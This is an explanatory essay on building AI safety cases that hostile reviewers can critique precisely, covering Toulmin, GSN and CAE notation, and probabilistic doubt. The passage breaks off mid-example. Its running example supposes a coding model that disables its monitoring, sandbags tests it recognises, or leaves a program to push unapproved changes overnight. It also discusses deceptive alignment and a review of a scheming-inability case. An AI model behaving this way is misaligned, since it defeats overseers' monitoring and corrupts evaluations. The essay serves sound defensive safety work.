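# Designing AI safety cases so that a hostile reviewer can say exactly where they disagree

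## What a safety case is and what it means to locate a disagreement

A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft write safety cases to persuade a regulator, or their own management, to let them build or run something dangerous. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, began adopting the practice in about 2024. A reader who rejects a safety case's conclusion may distrust the whole document, or may be able to point to the exact claim, step or piece of evidence that fails. Which of these happens depends partly on the reader and partly on how the developer built the argument.

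*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketches all four for an imaginary AI model. The objective is a chance of less than one in ten million per year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model is unable to cause serious harm even if it tries. The evidence includes test results and a report from outside experts who attacked the system. The scope is use by anyone with a free online account, until better prompting or further training has improved the model beyond a stated margin. The developer then has to write a new case.

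In a safety case, the developer has to explain why the test results are enough to show that the risk is acceptable. Test results or a completed checklist of good practices are not enough without this argument, and readers presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

### Origins in other industries

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to three disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Britain's nuclear industry had the concept first, under the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. Flixborough, the Seveso accident of 1976 and the European legislation that followed brought it to other hazardous industries, according to *Regulatory reform*, an article by the safety consultancy Risktec. Piper Alpha killed 167 people, and the Cullen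 Inquiry into the disaster made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that regulations should require the operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations.

Before these reforms, companies in such industries mostly assured safety by following specific design rules. As Buhl and colleagues describe, the accidents of the 1960s to 1980s showed that a company could comply with every rule without ever assessing the safety of its system as a whole. A safety case makes the company responsible for that assessment. Rail, aviation, medicine, car manufacture and defence have since adopted the method.

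Defence also supplied the best-known failure. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, described it in a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The manufacturers had spent four years on the document and charged several hundred thousand pounds for it. The engineers at the aircraft's home base had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. It left 40 per cent of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the fatal one. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases in general had become "self-fulfilling prophesies", because their writers argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.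 He wanted to rename them "risk cases", not abolish them, and called the method invaluable when people use it properly.

It is hard to say how much safety cases reduce accidents. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who work in the field, say some existing criticisms rest on false premises but accept others as credible.

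### Who writes, who reviews and who decides

The developer writes a safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator, acts on it. In nuclear power the regulator both reviews and decides. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets out what ONR expects. The organisation that runs the plant owns the case and keeps legal responsibility for it, even where contractors write it. The organisation should make sure that an independent reviewer can trace the case from claims through arguments to evidence, and it should identify the weak points itself. ONR does not require any of the formal notations engineers have devised for setting out such arguments.

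*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) describes a review loop for AI companies. The writer sends the safety case to a red team, a group assigned to attack it. The red team either rejects the case and returns it with feedback or passes it to the decision-maker, who can also reject it with feedback or accept it.

Buhl and colleagues favour letting AI developers choose their own safety methods and then making them justify the choice, rather than follow fixed rules, because frontier systems change fast and differ from one another, experts have little confidence about which precise precautions would suffice, and developers know far more about their models than any regulator does. Safety cases also complement the frontier safety frameworks that many developers have published, which are company policies on how to assess and limit severe risks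 from their most capable models. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case concerns one system. In a safety case, the developer must show that it kept to its framework and also argue that doing so makes the system safe. For example, if the framework permits release below some threshold of dangerous capability, the developer must justify that threshold in the safety case.

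By 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written versions of the safety case idea into their policies for more capable models. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that they also appear in international research agendas, including the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities.

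### The three parts of a located disagreement

According to Buhl and colleagues, one benefit of a safety case is that it helps people communicate about disagreements, for instance over whether an argument is valid or how strong the evidence is. This benefit depends on critics making objections of a certain form, and on an argument that lets them do so.

A disagreement is located when the reviewer names the claim, step or evidence they reject, gives a reason, and says what follows for the conclusion. Suppose a company wants to let a model write and run code on its internal systems. Its safety case includes the claim that the model cannot switch off the monitoring software that records its actions. As evidence, the company reports 200 trials in which testers told the model to switch the software off and the model failed every time.

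One critic responds: "I don't trust this company's tests."

Another responds: "I accept that the model failed 200 times, but I reject the step from there to 'it cannot do it'. Each trial lasted thirty minutes and gave the model no access to the company's technical manuals, whereas in daily use it will work for hours with access to them. Without that step, nothing in the case shows that the monitoring will stay on. The company relies on monitoring to catch every other kind of misbehaviour, so it should not approve this use until it has repeated the trials under working conditions."

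The second critic objects to a single inference step, the move from the evidence to the claim above it, and does not dispute the testers' honesty or their count. Other people can check the critic's reason, because the test records will show how long the trials lasted and what the model could read. The critic also ties the failed step to the decision that the safety case supports. The claim about monitoring is a critical claim, meaning that the decision would change if the claim failed.

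An objection is much less useful if any of the three parts is missing. If a critic says that the inference is invalid but gives no reason, the developer can only contradict them. If a critic says only that thirty minutes is a short time, without saying which claim that weakens, the developer can agree and change nothing. If the critic leaves out the consequence, a decision-maker cannot tell whether the flaw is fatal or minor.

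The second critic may still be wrong. The company might reply that it also ran day-long trials with the manuals available, or that a second monitor runs on machines the model cannot reach. Either reply would answer the objection, and an onlooker could see that it did. The company cannot answer the first critic this way, because that critic has not said which test is at fault or what a better one would look like.

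General distrust can still be well founded. Anyone who said in 2005 that they didn't trust the Nimrod's safety case would have been right, but would not have told the Air Force what to fix. A reviewer could also have made the specific objection that, as Haddon-Cave later pointed out, the safety case never addressed the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel could meet very hot pipes. That objection would have identified the omission, explained why it mattered, and implied that the aircraft should not fly until someone closed the gap.

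The developer benefits most directly from a located objection because it shows what work to do next. In the example, the company knows which trials to rerun and under what conditions. The decision-maker, who may not know the system well, learns what the dispute is about and can ask both sides a narrow question, here whether thirty-minute trials are informative about day-long use. The critic becomes harder to dismiss, because a company cannot easily treat someone who has accepted most of its evidence and asked about one step as a general sceptic whom no evidence would satisfy. If the company leaves the question unanswered, everyone else can see that. Locating the objection does take effort, since the critic has to read the argument closely enough to find the step they dispute.

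### The hostile reviewer

A hostile reviewer tries, in good faith, to show that the system is not acceptably safe. "Hostile" describes the reviewer's stance towards the safety case's conclusion, not their manners or their motives towards the company.

The main reason for wanting such a person is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for a conclusion already reached and overlook evidence against it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in her lecture slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that people can always construct an argument that a system is safe, even when it isn't, and that people who set out to prove safety will focus on the evidence for it. Adding a second reader doesn't solve the problem, because reviewers have the same bias as the people who write the cases, as she wrote in a mailing-list post titled *NYTimes: The Next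 Accident Awaits*. A reviewer who starts by asking whether the argument for safety is convincing has already adopted the author's framing.

Leveson concluded that regulators should not certify systems on the basis of arguments for their safety. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) instead applies a suggestion from one of her books to reviewing such an argument. The reviewers examined Google DeepMind's public argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They approached it "with the mindset of trying to show" that the system was not safe to deploy, which they call a powerful technique for countering the confirmation bias of those who write a safety case. They were judging their own single review and had no neutral review of the same document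 to compare it with, but the reasoning is plausible, because people looking for ways a system could fail will examine possibilities that its defenders have no motive to consider.

Financial incentives reinforce the bias. Barrett and colleagues describe intense commercial pressure on AI developers to release products, and the company that writes the safety case also profits if the case supports release. Haddon-Cave saw the equivalent in defence, where safety cases tended to reach the conclusion that the customer or designer wanted. A reviewer who is trying to reach the opposite conclusion helps to offset this pressure.

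The reviewer's good faith matters as much as their hostility, because Leveson's argument also applies to reviewers. Someone whose goal is to prove a system unsafe will find evidence for that and be tempted to ignore the rest. A located objection limits this problem because it names the step, gives a checkable reason and states the consequence, so other people can test it without trusting the reviewer's motives. Good faith also requires the reviewer to withdraw an objection once the developer has met it, and to make a real effort to find flaws, since a search that finds nothing is reassuring only if the searcher was able and motivated to find something.

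A hostile reviewer of an AI safety case can object that the system under test may itself influence the result, an objection with no counterpart for a reactor or an aircraft. A model may deliberately underperform on a test, which is called sandbagging. It may also recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness and may change how it behaves. Either could make a reassuring result misleading. Barrett and colleagues list gaps in DeepMind's case, including the lack of proof that the model had not sandbagged its evaluations.

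### Writing safety cases while experts disagree

In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explained why it had begun to produce safety case sketches. These are best guesses at how a safety argument for a future, more capable model might run, with assumptions in place of experiments that nobody has yet done. Researchers don't agree on what makes an AI system safe. "The disagreements are wide!" the institute wrote, and it treated them as a reason to start writing arguments down rather than wait for agreement. Publishing a possible argument lets other researchers scrutinise and improve it, and often prompts new research.

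Researchers disagreed fundamentally about whether sufficiently capable models will try to subvert the measures meant to control them, whether people can keep supervising systems more capable than themselves with the help of other AI models, and whether mathematical proofs of safety can ever cover frontier models. As a result, two experts may reject the same safety case for unrelated reasons, or one may accept it because of an assumption that the other has not noticed.

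AISI therefore wanted the sketches to be detailed, even where the details were guesses. Its example is a safety case that rests on a red team's failure to break the controls around a model. The author of the sketch has to specify where the model runs, which controls apply and what the red team may do, including whether it may repeatedly try to persuade the model to act against its training. Guessed details make a sketch less general but easier to check for holes, because a critic can dispute a stated limit on the red team more easily than a general assurance that the controls are robust.

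The institute did not expect good structure to settle the disputes, because most of the crucial details would rest on scientific debate about experiments and their results, however a developer laid out the argument. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, writing for the same institute, also listed as an open problem how a developer should specify the top-level claim, the conclusion that the whole case is meant to support.

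## Splitting a safety argument into claims, steps and evidence

The company that wants its model to run code on its internal systems might open its safety case with "The model is safe for internal use." A critic who disagrees can only reject the claim as a whole. "Safe" could mean that the model leaks no data, damages no software or never deceives its users. "Internal use" may or may not include contractors, and the claim has no end date.

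Authors can use three established methods to break such a sentence into parts. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed the oldest in 1958 as an account of everyday argument. Engineers later developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which both lay out a safety argument as a tree with the conclusion at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

### Toulmin's model

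Toulmin described how a person defends a claim against a challenger. Hitchcock and Verheij's *Introduction* (2006) to a book of essays on his model follows the exchange step by step. The challenger asks "What have you got to go on?", and the defender offers facts, which Toulmin called data and others call grounds. If the challenger accepts the facts but asks how they lead to the claim, the defender gives a warrant, a general rule that facts of this kind entitle people to draw conclusions of that kind. If the challenger doubts the rule, the defender needs backing for it, such as a statute or a set of statistics. A qualifier, such as "presumably", shows how firmly the warrant supports the claim, and a rebuttal lists circumstances in which the warrant would not apply.

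Suppose the company calls its model M. In Toulmin's terms, its argument might run:

- Claim: M is safe for internal use.
- Grounds: In 200 trials, M failed to switch off the software that monitors it.
- Warrant: A model that fails at a task in 200 trials will also fail at it in daily use.
- Backing: The company's earlier models never did at work what they had failed to do in trials.
- Qualifier: Presumably.
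- Rebuttal: Unless M underperformed on purpose, or has help in daily use that it lacked in the trials.

Here the author has to write down the warrant. A hurried author would leave it out and go straight from the trials to the conclusion. With the warrant written down, a reader can see that it falls short, because it supports the claim that M will not switch off the monitoring, which is much narrower than the claim that M is safe.

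An author can fill in all six parts and still not define "safe". Toulmin's scheme also describes a single step, which he called a micro-argument, but a safety case has dozens of steps. Statements are easy to mislabel, too. James Klumpp, a contributor to the book, reports that students have great difficulty telling data from warrants when they have to write each part as a proposition.

Scholars disagree about how general a warrant is. Lilian Bermejo-Luque reads it as a statement about the case at hand, such as "if model M failed these 200 trials, then M cannot do the task." James Freeman reads it as a general rule that must also hold in other cases. Freeman's version is more useful to a hostile reviewer, who can test the rule by looking for another model that failed every trial but later did the task in deployment.

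Toulmin also thought that the standards for judging an argument vary by field. Researchers in frontier AI have not agreed on such standards, so a reviewer may reject the company's backing on grounds the company does not accept. Some philosophers object that, on Toulmin's view, nobody outside a field could criticise the standards its specialists have set. Four of the essays that Hitchcock and Verheij introduce try to avoid that result.

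### Goal Structuring Notation

Researchers at the University of York, strongly influenced by Toulmin, developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, evidence from 2014 indicated that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), written by engineers and academics who use the notation, defines six elements.

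| Element and shape | What the author writes | Example for M |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (rectangle) | A claim, as a single proposition | No change that M makes reaches customers' software without an engineer's approval. |
| Strategy (parallelogram) | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it | Argument over each stage at which the company can stop such a change |
| Solution (circle) | A reference to an item of evidence | Log of the 200 trials |
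| Context (rounded box) | Information that limits or explains a goal or strategy | Use by company engineers on the development network, 1 March to 31 August |
| Assumption (oval marked A) | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | M can reach customers' software only through the development network. |
| Justification (oval marked J) | A reason for including a goal or choosing a strategy | The company cannot yet show that M would never attempt such a change. |

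Arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context, assumptions and justifications. No goal may support itself, even indirectly. A small hollow diamond marks a line of argument that the author has not developed.

An author who follows these rules has to put each claim in its own box and attach each item of evidence to a particular claim. Readers can then see when a test report supports no claim or a claim has nothing beneath it, and software can find some of these errors. A context applies to everything beneath the goal it is attached to, so the company can state its dates and network once.

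The diagram can still leave much hidden. Strategies are optional, so an author may draw arrows from three goals to the one above without explaining why the three are enough. The circle for the trials contains only the name of a document, so a reader cannot tell from the diagram whether the document records 200 failures or 199. An author can also put the most doubtful statement in the argument in an oval marked A and offer no support for it.

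The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns about jumps of this kind. In its example, the claim that a plant meets a requirement for "defence in depth" (several layers of protection) is supported only by a circle labelled "Plant design". The notation permits this, but a reader cannot tell how the design meets the requirement. The group advises adding claims in between. It also warns against narrowing a claim until it is easy to support, and gives the example of claiming that a system is safe on Tuesdays.

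### Claims-Arguments-Evidence

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation has only three main elements: claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) use it in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to create unacceptable cyber risk. They chose it over Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) because newcomers find CAE diagrams easier to read.

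An author could connect claims in many ways, so Bloomfield and Netkachova analysed the structure of real cases and derived five standard steps in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (2014). Decomposition splits a claim into claims about its parts. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. Concretion makes a vague claim precise, calculation works out one value from others, and evidence incorporation links a claim directly to an item of evidence.

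Most steps also need a side-claim, which states a condition that must hold for the step to be valid. In a decomposition, the side-claim is usually that the list of parts is complete. In a substitution, it is that the two things are alike in the ways that matter. For example, Goemans and colleagues replace the claim that a model is poor at finding software vulnerabilities with the claim that it fails a set of vulnerability-finding tasks. Their side-claim is that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world.

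The template goes from the top-level claim to the evidence in three stages. The author first lists the easiest ways the model could cause serious harm, such as helping someone with no technical expertise attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The author then chooses tasks to stand in for the skills required, and finally reports how the model performed on them. A critic can accept the results but reject the choice of tasks, or accept both and argue that the list of attacks is incomplete.

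CAE can also expose vagueness in the evidence itself. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) discusses a case that rests on the claim that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures, so the paper changes the claim to N successes in a row with no other failures. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends two separate claims above each item of evidence. The first states what was measured, for example that M never switched off the monitoring in 200 trials. The second states what the result means, for example that M cannot switch it off. An author who has to write both can't present the second as a test result.

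With these tools, the company can rewrite its opening sentence. It first fixes its terms. The harm is a change that M makes to customers' software and that no engineer has approved. The system consists of M, the coding tool through which engineers use it, the monitoring software and the duty staff who answer its alarms. The setting is the company's development network, with its own engineers as the only users. The claim holds from 1 March to 31 August, or until the company retrains M or gives it new tools, if that happens sooner. The tree then looks like this:

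- Top-level claim: Under these conditions, no change that M makes reaches customers' software without an engineer's approval.
  - Side-claim: M can reach customers' software only through the development network. (Evidence: access records.)
  - Claim: The monitoring software runs whenever M does.
    - Claim: M never switched the software off in 200 trials. (Evidence: trial logs.)
    - Side-claim: If M could switch it off in daily use, it would have done so in at least one trial.
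    - Side-claim: The coding tool halts M if the software stops for any other reason.
  - Claim: While it runs, the software flags every unapproved change on its way from the development network to customers.
    - Claim: It flagged all 60 unapproved changes that testers planted. (Evidence: test report.)
    - Side-claim: M cannot write a change that is harder to detect than the planted ones.
  - Claim: Duty staff block every flagged change before it reaches customers.
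    - Claim: They did so in all 12 surprise drills, within 25 minutes each time. (Evidence: drill records.)
    - Side-claim: Staff respond as fast at all hours as they did in the drills, and every change waits an hour before release.

Five critics who all reject the conclusion can now attach their objections in five different places.

| Where the critic objects | Reason | What follows |
|---|---|---|
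| The top-level claim | It covers changes to software but not theft of customers' data, which M can also read. | The case cannot justify internal use as a whole until the company deals with theft or takes away M's access to the data. |
| The step from the three main claims to the top-level claim | M could leave behind a program that sends a change to customers at night, when M is no longer running and the monitoring may be off. | All three claims could be true and the harm could still happen. The company must run the monitoring at all hours. |
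| The side-claim that M would have switched the monitoring off in a trial if it could | M may have recognised the trials and underperformed on purpose. | The 200 failures do not show what M can do. The company needs evidence that M was trying. |
| The test report on the 60 planted changes | The testers used the previous version of the monitoring software. | The company should repeat the test on the current version before it approves the use. |
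| The claim that staff block every flagged change | One Sunday in February, staff took three hours to answer an alarm, and the change had already gone out. | The claim is false as it stands. The company needs weekend cover or an automatic block. |

The five critics' objections would take very different amounts of work to answer. Repeating the test of planted changes might take the company a day, but perhaps nobody knows how to show that M was performing as well as it could. If the company had given only the original sentence, all five critics could have said only that they did not believe it.

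The tree also shows that only one of the five side-claims has evidence beneath it. A reader of a prose report might have missed that, because the report would probably not have mentioned the other four conditions. But an author using CAE can still write a side-claim so broad that it hides the difficulty. "The trials were representative" could cover their length, the tools M had, the information it could read and how hard it tried, and a critic would have to separate these before objecting. CAE also does not help an author find harms they haven't thought of, and nothing in this tree would have prompted the company to consider data theft.

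### Deductive and inductive steps

Most safety cases rely on inductive steps, in which the lower claims strongly support the claim above them but do not guarantee it. In a deductive step, the claim above must be true if the lower claims are. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to state the side-claims that make each step deductive, and to use inductive steps only where they have no alternative. They do not expect the premises to be certain, only that the evidence for them passes some threshold of credibility. But if every step is deductive, any doubt about the conclusion must come from doubt about a particular premise.

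To check whether a step is deductive, a reviewer can try to imagine a case where all the lower claims are true but the claim above is false. The program that M leaves running overnight is such a case, so the top step in the company's tree is not deductive. The company can repair the step by adding a claim that the monitoring runs at all hours and finding evidence for it. A reviewer who had only asked whether the three main claims supported the conclusion well could easily have accepted the step.

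Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example, in which an engineer argues that a testing process is sound because the method of judging results and the procedure are sound and the testers examined the actual software. The conclusion follows only if nothing else could go wrong with the tests. The engineer should state this assumption as a side-claim and support it with evidence, much as engineers justify a list of hazards. If nobody can yet say what is missing from a step, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side-claim that says, in effect, "something missing here". It has no supporting evidence, so every reader can see the gap.

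The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group takes the more traditional view that safety arguments are generally inductive. Its example is an argument that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the car is travelling at 80 miles an hour. The conclusion seems to follow until we learn that the car is on a private road. In theory, a critic can always find another such fact, so the group advises reviewers to use judgement rather than seek an unattainable deductive argument.

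Toulmin's model suggests a further objection. In the company's tree, the side-claim that M would have switched off the monitoring in a trial if it could have is a warrant. Toulmin preferred to treat a warrant as a licence to draw a conclusion rather than as another premise. Adding the side-claim as a premise makes the step deductive without adding any information about M. An author could make any argument deductive by adding the side-claim "if this evidence is correct, the conclusion is true".

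This objection is strongest against substitutions, where the side-claim often just restates the leap from test to reality. Even there, the leap is now stated as a separate claim that needs evidence and that a critic can reject. Requiring deduction helps more in a decomposition, because someone who has to defend a list as complete will look for missing items and sometimes find one. The two positions are also closer than they sound. Bloomfield and Rushby accept uncertainty at the bottom of the tree, where evidence supports claims. The working group tells reviewers to look for circumstances in which the premises are true and the conclusion false, which is how to check whether a step is deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule gives the author a reason to make that check before a critic does.

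### Evidence that structure helps readers

The strongest evidence comes from teaching. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, studied a 12-week seminar at Princeton University in which first-year students learned to draw arguments from philosophy papers as tree diagrams. They compared the 105 students who took the seminar between 2013 and 2017 with 56 other first-year students, many of whom had wanted to take it but couldn't get a place. Both groups took logical reasoning tests from the US law school entrance exam at the start and end of the semester.

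The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end than at the start, while the comparison group answered 0.5 more. The difference in improvement was 0.71 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). A grader who did not know which students had taken the seminar also marked 15 essays by seminar students and 44 by students on a philosophy lecture course. The seminar essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher for structure, accuracy and understanding combined, but the interval was wide (0.26 to 1.48) because there were so few essays.

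These are large effects for a university course, but the diagrams may not have caused them. The researchers could not assign students at random. The seminar students also spent more than five hours a week on exercises and received detailed individual feedback, while the comparison group had no special training in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the diagrams from that of intensive teaching. Some earlier studies of argument mapping that used the same kind of law school test found only slight improvements.

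The students also drew the diagrams themselves, whereas a board member might receive a finished tree from the developer. If the benefit comes from deciding what supports what, a reviewer would gain more by reading a safety case in prose and drawing their own tree than by studying the developer's.

Evidence on whether finished diagrams help readers is mixed. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi report that in their experiments, master's students understood security risks better from tables than from icon-based diagrams. In other comprehension experiments, readers have done better with diagrams on some tasks and with text on others. Few of these experiments concern safety arguments, and engineers still disagree about whether GSN, CAE or plain prose serves readers best. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that industries adopted the safety case itself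 because it seemed sensible. A direct test would give one group of reviewers a flawed safety case as prose and another group the same case as a tree, then count the flaws each group could find and name. Until someone runs such a test on AI safety cases, the argument for structure rests mainly on examples like the company's tree.

### Bad arguments in good diagrams

A neat tree may make a weak argument look rigorous. Every box has a number and every claim has something beneath it, so a busy decision-maker may assume that somebody has checked the content. The author's bias can also remain when an argument is put into this format. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, notes that researchers have found it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of such bias.

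Defenders of structured arguments reply that a bad argument is easier to criticise in a tree than in prose. They do not claim that the format makes an argument true, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group explicitly rules this out. Reviewers of prose cases often have to do what the group calls "industrial archaeology" to find the argument before they can judge it, so their first rounds of comments are about presentation. With a tree, they can start with the reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby add that standard building blocks prevent some common fallacies, such as generalising from a single case, because the author has to fill in the condition that would make the step valid. This reply is convincing as long as somebody reads the tree in order to attack it, but the objection still holds if every reader wants to approve the system.

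In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, three researchers at the University of York also worry that frontier AI safety cases could become "paper safety", a term they use for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a conclusion, as the Nimrod's did. They accept that researchers who write safety cases for AI don't intend this and use rigorous test methods. But they think it could happen by accident, because the field has borrowed the name and diagrams of safety cases without enough of the engineering practice behind them.

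The York researchers object that the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues supports one of its claims with evidence alone and gives no argument connecting the two. The claim is that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, meaning attacks unlike any seen before. The three items of evidence are that the developer monitors for such attacks, that it will revise the safety case if it finds any, and that it will respond effectively. GSN allows an author to attach evidence directly to a claim, so the fault is more in the reasoning than in the notation. Monitoring and a fast response might limit the damage from a new kind of attack, but they cannot show that the model poses no risk of one. If Goemans and colleagues had written out the missing step, they would have had to weaken the claim or find different evidence.

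The York researchers' main criticism is that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because planes don't crash during tests. They want a safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system. Goemans and colleagues deliberately limited their template to deployment decisions, so for that template the criticism is partly about scope. It does apply to the company's tree, which contains no claim about how the company trained M. The argument doesn't logically need one, because it is that the company would stop an unapproved change even if M attempted it. But several of the side-claims are weak, and evidence that training had made M less likely to attempt such a change would give the company a second argument if those claims failed.

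The York researchers draw an example GSN tree. Its top-level goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The level below covers two hazards. One is that the model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. For each hazard, the tree has separate goals for the controls the developer applies during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence beneath each goal.

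The division by stage would catch the gap in the company's tree, since an author would have to write something about training or leave that branch visibly empty. But the York tree has a gap near the top. Its authors say they chose two of many possible hazards, and controlling those two does not show that a system will cause no catastrophe. Its evidence consists of published research and techniques for AI in general. A developer who used the tree would have to add the remaining hazards, a side-claim that the list is complete, and test results from its own model.

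## How doubt about the conclusion divides among the premises

If every step of an argument is deductively valid, anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject at least one premise.

Suppose the company has repaired its safety case by running the monitoring software at all hours. Its conclusion, that no change M makes reaches customers' software without an engineer's approval, now follows from four premises:

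1. M can reach customers' software only through the development network.
2. The monitoring software runs at all hours.
3. While it runs, the software flags every unapproved change on its way to customers.
4. Duty staff block every flagged change before it reaches customers.

A reviewer who believes the conclusion is false must believe that at least one of these premises is false. But few reviewers are that definite, and they are more likely to say that they are 80 per cent sure of the conclusion and that this isn't enough. The philosopher Ernest Adams studied how partial doubt passes from premises to conclusions.

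### Adams's result

The doubt about a statement is one minus its probability, so someone who is 80 per cent sure of it has 20 per cent doubt. Adams's result is that the doubt about the conclusion of a valid argument cannot exceed the sum of the doubts about its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the original proof to Patrick Suppes in 1966.

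The proof is short. Let C be the conclusion and A₁ to Aₙ the premises. Because the argument is valid, C can be false only if some premise is false, so

P(not C) ≤ P(not A₁ or not A₂ or … or not Aₙ).

The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, because the sum counts some situations twice if two of the things can happen together. Mathematicians call this the union bound. It gives

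P(not C) ≤ P(not A₁) + P(not A₂) + … + P(not Aₙ).

*The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995) illustrates the bound with two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, laid lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. However they lie, they must overlap by at least 0.7. If the matches stand for the probabilities of two premises, the overlap is the probability that both are true. The doubt about the pair is therefore at most 0.3, the sum of the doubts about each premise (0.1 and 0.2).

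If a reviewer has 20 per cent doubt about the company's conclusion, their doubts about the four premises must therefore add up to at least 20 per cent, and they must have at least 5 per cent doubt about one of them. If the reviewer admits to only 2 per cent on each, the company can point out that this explains at most 8 per cent. The reviewer then has to raise one of the figures, lower their doubt about the conclusion, or deny that the argument is valid. If they deny that it is valid, the other 12 per cent is doubt about the inference step, and they should be able to describe how all four premises could be true and the harm still happen.

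The bound works in only one direction, because a reviewer can doubt a premise more than the conclusion if they have other reasons to believe the conclusion. For example, they might have 30 per cent doubt that staff always respond in time but only 5 per cent doubt about the conclusion, because they think M is unlikely to attempt an unapproved change at all.

### When the doubts are too small to find

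With forty premises instead of four, the same 20 per cent doubt about the conclusion guarantees only that the reviewer has at least 0.5 per cent doubt about some premise. Hardly anyone can tell by reflection whether they are 99.5 or 99.9 per cent sure that a test log is accurate. A reviewer may therefore be consistent, and right to doubt the conclusion, yet find no premise to object to.

Philosophers call this the preface paradox. An author believes every statement in her book but writes in the preface that the book is bound to contain a mistake. Both attitudes are reasonable. Edgington explains the apparent conflict by treating belief as a matter of degree. Joining two near-certain statements lowers confidence only slightly, but joining hundreds can eliminate nearly all of it.

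Small doubts about each premise can add up to a large doubt about the whole, even in an argument of moderate length. If a reviewer is 98 per cent sure of each of twenty premises, and the premises are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.98 to the power of twenty, or about 67 per cent. The reviewer can therefore have a one-in-three doubt about the whole argument without seriously objecting to any one premise. If no two premises could fail together, the chance would drop to 60 per cent, the lowest that Adams's result allows. If a single shared flaw would make all twenty false, it could be as high as 98 per cent.

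This complicates the advice to split an argument into small claims, because splitting exposes gaps but also leaves less of the reviewer's doubt on each claim. Arranging the claims in a tree partly helps, since the reviewer can work down from the top. If the forty premises fall into four branches of ten, at least one branch must carry at least 5 per cent of the doubt, and a reviewer may well be able to identify that branch before finding the faulty premise in it.

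The developer can also make the conclusion depend less on each premise. Adams and Levine pointed out in 1975 that if every premise carries 5 per cent doubt, an argument that needs twenty of them cannot guarantee its conclusion any probability above zero. Arguments from many uncertain premises therefore need some redundancy. Suppose a safety case needs one premise with 1 per cent doubt and at least one of two monitors, each with 4 per cent doubt. Adding the doubts limits doubt about the conclusion to 9 per cent. A refined version of Adams's result gives each monitor's doubt half weight, because the monitors undermine the conclusion only if both fail, and this lowers the limit to 5 per cent. The lower limit holds even if the monitors are not independent.

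### Dividing a gap between two readers

Adams's result constrains one reader's beliefs. A developer and a reviewer who disagree also want to know how much each premise contributes to their disagreement. To find out, both can go through the same steps in the same order and assign each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps hold. For each person, the probability that every step holds is then the product of these conditional probabilities, whether or not the steps are independent.

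Suppose both sides accept the first of the company's four premises, about the development network. The developer puts the remaining three at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and the reviewer at 0.95, 0.98 and 0.70. The product is 0.94 for the developer and 0.65 for the reviewer.

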